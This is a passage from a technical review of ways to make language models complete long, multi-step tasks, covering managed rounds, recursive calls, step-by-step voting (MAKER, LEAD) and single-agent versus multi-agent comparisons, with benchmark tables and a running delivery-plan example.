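| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 5 |

The final check helped as much as the outline but added about two minutes per task, while the outline added about ten. Using both gained less than the sum of their separate gains, so they probably prevent some of the same failures. The differences are small, and a second run might give a different result. A gain of 3.3 points over 104 tasks is equivalent to turning three or four complete failures into perfect scores. The version with neither feature also beat the full system on 12 tasks.

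Even that version had tools and compressed its early history when the context filled up, because the system couldn't complete the tasks otherwise. The experiment therefore compares an outline with a well-managed single growing context, and doesn't include a true single pass.

The check can find large omissions. In one task, the subtask for editing a slide deck failed with a file error. The checking call detected that the presentation was missing, and the repair stage produced it. The check sent nine of the 104 tasks for repair, and six of those then passed. A conflict between two slides, such as different dates for the same event, would be harder to detect because the checker is a language model with no validator to rely on.

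### Managed rounds

An outline written at the start can turn out to be wrong. *GVS5H* (short for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans"; Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model revises its plan after every step as it writes programs to solve hard competition problems. Every call starts with a fresh context, and information passes between calls only through a *ledger*, a small set of files that hold the problem, plan, notes, task list and current program.

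A round works like this:

1. A call in the role of manager reads the problem and writes a short plan with three to six tasks.
2. A worker call lists the main difficulty, possible approaches and likely pitfalls in the notes, without writing any code.
3. The manager updates the task list and either declares the problem solved or picks the next task.
4. A new worker does that task, then rewrites the program and the notes.
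5. An ordinary program runs the code on the problem's public examples. If it fails, the loop has to continue even if the manager has declared the problem solved.

Steps 3 to 5 can repeat up to ten times. The plan is limited to 4,000 characters and the notes to 8,000, so the context doesn't keep growing as it does in AgentWrite.

The same model plays both roles. Gao and colleagues compared this setup with a single call to that model on 100 problems, running each five times and capping output at 128,000 tokens per call.

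| Model | Single call | With manager | Single calls that hit the cap | Managed calls that hit the cap | Cost per 100 problems, single / managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | 0 of 500 | 0 of 3,392 | $3.41 / $11.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0 of 500 | 0 of 3,498 | $0.41 / $1.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | 150 of 500 | 108 of 3,235 | $18.95 / $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | 51 of 500 | 92 of 3,141 | $2.73 / $5.76 |
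| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | 11 of 500 | 49 of 3,525 | $3.46 / $15.43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | not tested | 3 of 500 | – | $61.11 / – |

All five models improved with a manager, and a cheap model with a manager sometimes matched a more expensive model without one. Luna with a manager scored about the same as Terra alone for less than half the price. Flash-Next with a manager cost about a tenth as much as a single call to Fable 5 and scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance.

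### How much of this is an escape from truncation?

Managed rounds could help because each call has its own output cap, so a model that reasons for too long gets another chance. This explanation doesn't apply to Terra and Luna, because none of their calls reached the cap. Terra's single calls averaged only about 2,700 output tokens per problem, including reasoning.

Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.6 points higher with the managed version than with single calls, but only 5.6 of those points came from cases where the single call produced no code. There were 35 such cases among the 500 single calls, and the managed version solved 28 of them. When Gao and colleagues raised the cap for single calls to 250,000 tokens, close to the model's whole context window, the score rose by only 3.2 points. Even then, 124 calls ran out of tokens, including one in which the model wrote the same sentence about letters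 of the alphabet 7,743 times.

So a higher cap would not have helped most of these calls, but stopping them and starting again did. When a worker in the managed version reaches the cap, a short new call summarises its reasoning for the manager, so that a good approach is kept even if the worker never finishes. On one problem, the single call found the right method but kept re-examining special cases until its 250,000 tokens ran out. The managed version wrote the same method into the plan and finished the program in five calls.

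The rest of the gain has several possible causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The managed version used about three times as many output tokens on average. It could also run its code on public examples for 73 of the 100 problems, while the single call couldn't run any code. Terra's reasoning was at OpenAI's default setting, so a single call with a higher setting might have closed some of the gap. Another fair comparison would be three independent attempts, with a program choosing one that passes the public examples.

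An earlier version of the method, which didn't run the examples, raised Claude Opus 5 from 88 to 95 per cent but left Kimi K3 at 86. These figures come from one run each, through a service that sometimes cut responses short. With reasoning switched off, Kimi K3 improved from 33 to 76 per cent, still below the 86 per cent it scored in a single call with reasoning. The ledger therefore seems to replace part of what a reasoning model already does.

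Terra's gain also depends on a correction to the grading. The benchmark's software marked some correct programs wrong because it kept supplying the first line of the input to programs that read their input in a certain way. It also rejected valid answers to problems with more than one solution. Terra's gain was 2.8 points before Gao and colleagues fixed these faults and 7.2 points after. The corrections look justified, but a difference of a few points can depend heavily on the grader.

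A written plan can also make results worse. In one test, the score of Qwen3.6-35B without reasoning fell from 35 to 27 per cent. On one problem, the brainstorming call identified the efficient method that had worked in the single call, but rejected it as too error-prone and chose a slower one. A later worker then implemented the slower method with a bug. Every worker gets the same notes, so one bad decision affects all later calls.

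These results come from short programs. The examples Gao and colleagues describe are about 1,900 to 4,600 characters long, so the difficulty was working out how to solve the problem, not writing a long answer. The method as it stands can't produce an output longer than one response, because a worker rewrites the whole program each time. Rewriting it whole does make contradictions easier to avoid, since nobody has to join separately written parts. To use the method for the delivery plan, the firm could replace the public examples with a plan validator. If line 57 were impossible, the validator would report that to the manager.

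### Recursive calls

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a method that removes the limit on both input and output. Suppose the delivery firm wants a table of every delivery mentioned in a year of emails. A program stores the emails as a variable in a Python session. The model doesn't see them at first. It sees only how long the text is, a short sample and instructions for using the session. It then writes code to look at parts of the text and to call a language model on them. A simplified version of such code might be:

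```
rows = []
for batch in split(emails, 100):
    reply = ask_model("List each delivery, one per line", batch)
    rows += reply.splitlines()
Final = "\n".join(rows)
```

The program runs the code and shows the model only the beginning of the printed output, so the model's context stays short. Each call to `ask_model` starts with a fresh context that contains one batch of emails. When the variable `Final` has a value, the program returns it as the answer. The table could have 50,000 rows even though no single call writes more than a few hundred.

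A coding agent that can call other models doesn't automatically have this ability. If the agent has to write out each request itself, it can make only a limited number of them, whereas a loop can make thousands. And if it has to write the final answer itself, the output cap still limits the answer's length.

The clearest test of long outputs is OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues built from the OOLONG benchmark. The input is about 32,000 tokens of general-knowledge questions, each with the ID of the user who asked it. The model has to work out what kind of answer each question needs, such as a place or a number, then list every pair of users who meet a condition. In one run, the list had 10,731 pairs, or about 160,000 characters. The F1 score combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed.

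| Method | GPT-5 | Cost per query | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | $0.16 | 0.1 | $0.05 |
| Coding agent with model calls, input in context | 28.4 | $1.11 | 0.1 | $1.49 |
| Input as a variable, no model calls | 43.9 | $0.69 | 17.3 | $1.77 |
| One level of model calls | 58.0 | $0.33 | 23.1 | $1.02 |
| Up to two levels | 65.5 | $0.33 | 19.0 | $1.61 |
| Up to three levels | 76.0 | $0.39 | 21.1 | $1.67 |

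In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5 mini answered the calls made from the code. With two or three levels of calls, a called model can open its own Python session and make further calls.

GPT-5's score of 0.1 probably has a lot to do with output length. At its price of $10 per million output tokens, $0.16 pays for at most 16,000 tokens, including reasoning, and a list of 10,731 pairs needs at least 46,000. Most of the improvement came before any recursion, when GPT-5 scored 43.9 with the input in a variable and no model calls. A short loop can print every pair once the program has identified the qualifying users. Adding model calls then helped label the questions, which is hard to do with keyword searches. The test has only 20 queries, so the differences between levels are less certain than the initial increase from 0.1.

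The original OOLONG has inputs of 131,000 tokens and short answers. GPT-5 scored 44 alone, 36 with the input in a variable and 56 with one level of calls, and the average cost rose from $0.14 to $0.43. With one level of calls, the method gained only 12 points over GPT-5 alone on these short answers, compared with 58 on OOLONG-Pairs. The calls mattered at least as much here as on OOLONG-Pairs, since the method did worse than GPT-5 alone without them.

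### What can go wrong in the code

A loop builds the whole list of pairs from one set of labels, so the lines can't contradict each other, but one wrong label can make many of them wrong. If the program wrongly includes one user in a group of 147, it adds 146 false pairs. In the email example, the calls for two batches might return different dates for the same delivery, and neither call would have the other's answer. The code would catch this only if the model had written a check that groups the rows by package number and looks for disagreements.

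The model can also build a good answer and then fail to return it. Zhang and colleagues describe a run on OOLONG-Pairs in which Qwen3-Coder had a complete list in a variable after its first step. It tried to return the list in the wrong format, regenerated the answer several times, and finally wrote out a new answer instead of returning the list. The new answer was wrong. Qwen3-Coder also made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and these spread to the lower levels, which would explain why extra levels didn't help it.

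Detailed advice on splitting a problem can help when its subproblems depend on each other. On LongCoT-mini, a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 per cent alone, 50.6 with recursion, and 65.6 with recursion and this advice. The advice was to list the subproblems and what each depends on, solve them in order, and check each answer before using it, for example by accepting it only if a second call gives the same answer. Without the advice, recursion lowered the mathematics score from 26 to 5.6 per cent. Similar advice without recursion raised the mathematics score to 37 per cent but lowered the overall score to 28.6, so the advice helped overall only when the model could hand the parts to separate calls.

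### Recursion on shorter inputs

Zhang and colleagues report that recursion beat GPT-5 on their tests whenever the input was longer than about 16,000 tokens. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found a much higher threshold, with recursion often scoring lower than the plain model on inputs below 131,000 tokens. They ran about 650 OOLONG tasks, with inputs from a thousand to several million tokens, and about 500 tasks from LongBench-v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, conversations and code.

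Differences in the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Recursion was more useful for finding things in code and tables than for understanding a document or a conversation, and Zhang and colleagues used only the code questions from LongBench-v2. But the two teams also disagree about OOLONG, despite using the same kind of task and two of the same models. They ran their systems slightly differently, and it isn't clear which result a third test would support.

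Alizadeh and colleagues also question whether recursion explains the gains on long inputs. With GPT-5, removing the recursive calls and keeping only the code raised accuracy from 59.5 to 65.2 per cent on the code questions, and from 86.0 to 89.7 per cent on questions about a collection of 1,000 documents. On OOLONG, it lowered the score from 53.0 to 50.5. Qwen3-Coder scored higher with the calls on all three tests.

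Their own method generates eight programs for each question and keeps those that agree with the most common answer. Among these, it picks the program $p$ with the highest value of

$$s(p) = \text{Len}(p) \times \sum_{t} \log\frac{\nu_t}{100}$$

where $\text{Len}(p)$ is the number of tokens the model wrote and $\nu_t$ is the confidence, out of 100, that it stated at step $t$. The sum is never positive, so the score favours short runs with high confidence. With GPT-5 on OOLONG, this scored 65.5, compared with 53.0 for a single recursive run. The eight runs happen at the same time, so the user doesn't wait much longer, but they use roughly eight times as much computation.

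Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test OOLONG-Pairs, so none of this shows that recursion is a bad way to produce long answers. Their selection method would also be hard to apply there, because eight runs may well produce the same name or number but would seldom produce exactly the same list of 10,000 pairs.

### Problems longer than the training examples

Separate contexts may also affect what a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One kind of model wrote all its working in a single growing text. The other opened a fresh context for each inner expression and passed back only the result: 4 for double(2), 6 for square(4), then 7 for add(6, 1). Both learned from the same worked solutions, each at most 595 tokens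 long.

| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Fresh contexts | Single growing text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On problems no longer than those in training, the two models did equally well. On longer ones, the accuracy of the model with the growing text soon fell to about the level of guessing a digit. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model can represent the correct rule with only a constant factor more parameters, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure. They argue that seeing the whole text lets the model learn a simpler rule that happens to work in training.

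To test this, they made training examples in which the result of one inner expression always equalled the final answer. On new problems where the two differed, the model with the growing text copied the inner result 93 per cent of the time and got 7 per cent of the answers right. The model with fresh contexts, whose context didn't include that result when it gave the final answer, got 87 per cent right.

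These models have only six layers, and the researchers gave them correct examples of how to split each problem. A general-purpose model like GPT-5 has to decide for itself where to split, and it has seen far more varied text, so the gap may be much smaller. Even with fresh contexts, the small models' accuracy fell to 76 per cent in the longest group, because some single subproblems were longer than any in training.

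## How can a million dependent steps be completed without an error?

Even if each step gets its own short call, a model that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right will make about a thousand mistakes in a million steps. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, it would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million. Meyerson and colleagues addressed this by asking for every step several times and choosing the answer by vote. In 2025 their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write reasoning tokens before it answers.

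### One move per call

Each prompt contains the rules, a worked example with three disks, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. Under the strategy, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with one move and the resulting position, and a program copies both into the next prompt.

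Because the prompt includes the previous move, the model only has to apply the correct half of the strategy, see which disks are on top, and write out the new positions of the 20 disks. It doesn't have to work out how far the solution has progressed. Earlier experimenters gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the much harder task of continuing from a position alone, and it failed from about eight disks upward.

### Voting until one answer leads

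MAKER gives the model the same question repeatedly and counts identical answers. It stops when one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. With $k = 3$, the step is settled if the first three answers match. If the second answer differs but the next three match the first, the vote ends at four to one.

To see how well this works, let $p$ be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins by $k$. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins by $k$, and the first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. Every possible vote pairs up in this way, so the chance that the right answer wins is

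$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Voting therefore raises the odds of a right answer to the power $k$. If a task has $s$ steps and each call handles $m$ of them, there are $s/m$ votes to win, and the chance of completing the whole task without an error is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s/m}$$

The table shows the result for a model that is right 99 per cent of the time and writes one step per call.

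| Lead required ($k$) | Odds of getting one step right | Success over 1,000,000 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | practically 0% | 13% |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically 0% | 98% |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 36% | 99.98% |
| 4 | 96 million to 1 | 99% | over 99.99% |

A lead of two would be enough for a task as long as the delivery plan.

### Why small steps are cheap to vote on

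A vote takes about $k/(2p-1)$ answers on average, or 4.1 for a lead of four at 99 per cent accuracy. At that accuracy, raising the required lead by one multiplies the odds of a correct result by 99, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. A hundred million steps would need a lead of five instead of four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, and the total number of answers grows roughly as $s \ln s$.

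With several steps per call, two answers count as the same only if every step in them matches. Meyerson and colleagues assume that each subtask has one right answer and one common wrong one, and that any other answer is wasted. The expected cost is then about

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of generating one step. This grows exponentially with $m$, because $p^{m-1}$ shrinks. At 99 per cent accuracy and with the same lead, 100 steps per call cost 2.7 times as much as one step per call, and 1,000 steps per call cost about 23,000 times as much.

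The increase is slow at first, though. Ten steps per call cost only 9 per cent more by this formula, but it leaves out the cost of the rules and strategy repeated in every prompt. With that included, a few steps per call may well be cheaper than one.

### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER doesn't count an answer as a vote if it runs past 750 tokens or is in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model's answer tends to ramble when its reasoning has gone wrong. In one response, GPT-4.1 mini treated a disk as free to move although the smallest disk lay on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves when there should have been exactly one under the strategy. It kept going over the same reasoning ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

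Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding the long answers hardly changes the average error rate because there were so few of them, but it matters more for steps on which the model keeps making mistakes. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. It happened on many more, especially when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them.

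The format check rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it catches lost or duplicated disks. It doesn't check whether the move is legal.

### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a random sample of steps. The rates changed little as the number of disks grew. Small models without reasoning made about as few mistakes as more advanced ones, and GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable. In two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times.

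The run used a lead of three, chosen to give a 95 per cent chance of success. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives 35 per cent for a lead of two and 99.9 per cent for a lead of three. The run needed more than three million calls, and the shortest response in the first round was 256 tokens, so the whole solution probably took at least 800 million output tokens. Listing the moves once, at 10 tokens each, would take about 10 million tokens.

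Three votes settled nearly every step, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially with each further round. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and at that step the third peg was listed as 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In the wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the peg. Some of these answers put 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end, so they counted as different answers and split the wrong vote. Both versions passed the format check because every disk was present. A program that checked for larger disks on top of smaller ones would have rejected both, but the researchers wanted to test the model without tools.

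Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the 20-disk run. An open-source implementation of the method, *maker rs*, used GPT-5 mini to solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes only 31 moves. With a plain prompt, the model systematically failed at the second move, so voting couldn't help. Adding worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning fixed this.

### When the same mistake wins the vote

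The right answer has to be more common than any wrong one at every step. A good average across steps isn't enough, because a single step where a wrong answer is more common can ruin a run of a million. Suppose a model gets one particular step right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead, the right answer wins 23 per cent of the time. Requiring a bigger lead makes this worse, and with a lead of four the right answer wins only 16 per cent of the time.

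Pushkin and Abbé found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, where $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers have to swap ends of a row in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. With 13 checkers of each colour, this takes 195 moves, almost the length of the delivery plan. They supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three. The last column shows their own method, LEAD.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
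|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers and never with 15 or 17, so length can't explain the failures. On most steps the models made almost no mistakes, but on a few "hard steps" they were wrong more than half the time.

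These experiments used voting but did not discard answers as MAKER does, and Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding would catch mistakes the model makes confidently. For this puzzle, it probably would catch many of them. On the hardest steps they show, the main error was dropping or adding a checker in a long row of the same colour, which makes the board too short or too long. A check like MAKER's, which counts the pieces, would reject those answers, and the right one could then win the vote. The table is therefore better evidence against voting alone than against the full method.

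LEAD first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the calls agree. If they don't, it looks ahead by prompting for eight moves at a time, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the remaining sequences. Starting earlier helps because a hard step can be easier when the model works up to it from a previous position. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got one step right half the time when prompted for it directly, 74 per cent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

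At that size, the extra calls brought LEAD's token use to about 7.8 million per solution, compared with 1.4 million for plain voting. LEAD also looks ahead only when the first answers disagree. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2's first answers agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70, and token use reached 43.5 million.

### Do better models make more varied mistakes?

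A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to outvote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the wrong answers that the same models gave with reasoning on and off, across five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The practical harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could make any difference. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

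On hard questions, a small model's most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that a majority vote over 64 answers did worse than a single answer on most problems in a difficult science test. Signals such as agreement among the first few answers or the model's uncertainty about each token didn't show which problems to vote on. The test used whole problems rather than single steps, so voting should do better on a task already divided into easy steps. But the results suggest it is risky to assume that a step is easy because the answers agree.

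Using different models could help, because they make different mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé found that the steps that were hard for one model were mostly not hard for another. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system built on this idea. A model splits the job into small actions, several different models carry out each one, and the system chooses the answer from the largest group with the same meaning. If the vote is close, the system asks for more answers.

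They report that this makes a system 14,700 times as reliable as a single agent. The figure looks calculated rather than measured, because dividing the 5 per cent error rate they assume for one answer by their target of 3.4 errors per million gives the same number. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. The checkers results give good reason to doubt that assumption, even if using several models makes it less wrong.

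### What the puzzle makes easy

Meyerson and colleagues answer several objections to their test. A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi, but they say the puzzle is a convenient way to test whether a system of language models can keep going for a million steps. They also argue that some safety-critical tasks can't tolerate even a few errors, and that aiming for zero exposes problems a laxer test would hide. They concede that a million calls create a million chances to fail. But a single long response also becomes less reliable with length, and nobody can correct it one step at a time.

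The MAKER researchers supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from finding one, and they note that models suggest this strategy most often themselves. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, also describes MAKER as executing "a known plan" and leaves planning for later.

These replies are fair, but they also show how much the puzzle simplifies the problem. Somebody has to know the strategy and where each step ends. Everything a call needs fits in a list of 20 numbers, and exactly one answer is right. The delivery plan can also be described briefly and exactly, by the positions of four trucks and 40 packages, but its next action may have several right answers. If truck 3 has to pick up packages 17, 18 and 19 at depot 5, it can load any of them first, so the votes may split among three correct answers and none may pull ahead for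 a long time. The firm could settle the loading order with a rule such as "load the lowest number first", but no rule that simple settles which depot the truck should visit next.

If the firm supplied the complete routes as well, every condition would hold, but then an ordinary program could print the 200 lines. MAKER would be more useful where each step requires some reading but has one right answer. Updating a stock record from thousands of handwritten delivery notes is a possible example, because each total depends on the previous one and no simple program can interpret the notes.

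In *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, Kar and Kumar (2025) object that real tasks seldom come already divided into steps, and that MAKER relies on brute-force repetition and never learns from experience. They propose a grid of 4,096 small agents that start with easy moves and pass uncertain ones to a larger model. They say this cut the number of samples by 40 to 70 per cent in early results. But they also test on the Tower of Hanoi, and each move of the solution has a fixed place on the grid before the agents begin, so the test doesn't show that a system can find the steps for itself.

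The best evidence that a system can find its own way to split a problem comes from a small multiplication experiment by Meyerson and colleagues. MAKER never had to find a split for the puzzle. In the experiment, the model proposes several ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and further calls vote on the best proposal. The system does the same to each half, up to a fixed depth, then solves the smallest pieces and votes on how to put them together. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95 per cent of those with six digits. But the chains of steps were very short compared with the puzzle's, and multiplication has exact answers, which are easy to compare.

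### When right answers look different

Exact matching is unreliable when two calls can give the same answer in different words. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes agents that sample several next actions on a web page and take the most common one. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites, the success rate fell from 22.6 per cent with one sample per step to 15.1 per cent with 20. Similar actions with different wording probably split the vote, so a less sensible action could win. On another test, WebArena-Lite, raising the number of samples from 10 to 20 made almost no difference.

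One remedy is to count votes by meaning. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026), a program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups answers with similar embeddings, and the largest group wins. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) describes a similar method that sets the number of groups by finding the widest gap between them. For mathematics, this method compares only the final answers instead.

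Similar meaning is a poor test of whether two proposed steps in a plan match. "Drive truck 3 to depot 5" and "drive truck 3 to depot 12" are so alike that comparing their embeddings could easily put them in one group, although one of them may strand a package. It would be safer to have every call answer in a fixed format, such as the truck, the action and the depot, and compare the fields exactly. Any remaining disagreements would be about what to do, and a vote can help settle those.

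## When does splitting the task make the result worse?

MAKER loses almost no information between calls, because 20 numbers describe the whole position of the puzzle. Most tasks are harder to summarize, and a note about a half-finished report or a ledger with unsettled payments may leave out a detail that matters later. Writing and reading notes also uses tokens that a single agent could use for the task itself. Splitting can still give a better result if the model gets much less accurate as its context grows.

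### The information argument

A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this observation into a proof that splitting can't help an ideal agent. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context of a single agent, and $M$ the messages that several agents would pass to each other instead. The agents write $M$ from $C$, so anything $M$ reveals about $Y$ was already in $C$. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

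$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I(Y;C)$ is the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$.

The same goes for the error rate. An agent with the full context could write the messages itself, ignore everything else and answer as an agent that sees only the messages would, so it would make no more mistakes. It could also do better if the messages left something out. In the delivery plan, they might omit that package 8 is waiting at the central depot.

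The argument assumes that the single agent has the same information and budget as the others. It also assumes what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", meaning that the agent uses a fact as well in a long context as in a short one. Du and colleagues found that real models don't. A fresh call with a short, accurate note may therefore beat an agent that has the whole history but uses it badly. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because it compares the note with the full context, not with the part the model uses.

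Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, adds that the argument is about what an ideal reader could work out. A real model often improves when it uses more computation on the same text, and exchanging messages is one way to do that. So even when every agent has the same information, only an experiment can show whether one agent or several will do better with a given number of tokens.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

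Tran and Kiela ran such an experiment on questions that require several linked facts. They gave a single agent and each group of agents the same total cap on reasoning tokens. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and another call writes the answer. In the parallel design, workers solve separate subtasks at the same time. In the debate design, two agents each answer the whole question and then criticise each other's answers. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

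| Cap on reasoning tokens | One agent | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The models hardly reasoned at all with 100 tokens, so we can learn little from the first row. From 500 tokens up, a single agent did best on average and generally used fewer tokens than the other designs. At 10,000 tokens, the designs that divided the question still scored about three to four points lower than the single agent, while debate, which doesn't divide it, scored almost as high.

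Splitting a task can lose a correct answer that the system has already found. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the sequential system was wrong on 124 questions. On 23 of these, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent also lost correct answers this way, on nine of the 72 questions that only the sequential system got right.

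Tran and Kiela then deliberately corrupted the context to test whether the sequential system would overtake the single agent when a model couldn't use its context well. With 30 per cent of the tokens replaced by random ones, a single Qwen3-30B agent stayed ahead. With 70 per cent replaced, the sequential system was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic never put the sequential system ahead. Few real prompts are as corrupted as the 70 per cent case, so the result shows that a reversal is possible but not where to expect one. The questions also have short answers, so no agent had to work with a context that grew over hundreds of steps.

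Comparisons without equal budgets tend to make splitting look better than it is, because several agents usually make more calls than one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system no longer led when the single model could sample several answers and vote. On average, multi-agent systems scored about four points lower than single-agent baselines that used voting or had a matched budget.

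In results from Choi et al. (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and a debate among five agents reached 71.5 per cent. A simple vote among the five answers the agents gave before debating reached 74.7 per cent, so the debate was less accurate than voting alone.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes counting a gain from using several agents only if the single agent had at least as many resources as they did, and a loss only if it had no more than they did. Gao and colleagues got better results after adding a manager, but the version with a manager used about three times as many output tokens, so the comparison is inconclusive by this rule.

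### A sequential task that several agents spoiled

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from 2025 and earlier. The teams did worst on PlanCraft, which involves making objects in Minecraft, and best on Finance Agent, which consists of research tasks for a junior analyst.

| Design | How the agents work | PlanCraft | Change from one agent | Finance Agent |
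|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Alone | 56.8% | – | 34.9% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them, and they also exchange some messages | 34.6% | −39% | 60.4% |
| Decentralised | They discuss the task with each other | 33.2% | −42% | 60.9% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and combines their work | 28.2% | −50% | 63.1% |
| Independent | They work separately, and a program joins their outputs | 17.0% | −70% | about 55% |

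A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move six blocks into the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The other two agents' messages used up the budget.

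In Finance Agent, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and the effect on operations. These jobs don't depend on each other, and a single agent doing them in order ran out of turns before it had searched widely enough.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum total number of iterations, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. This is fair for comparing them at similar compute, but it puts a team at a disadvantage when one member has to do nearly all the work in order. That may account for part of the teams' loss on PlanCraft.

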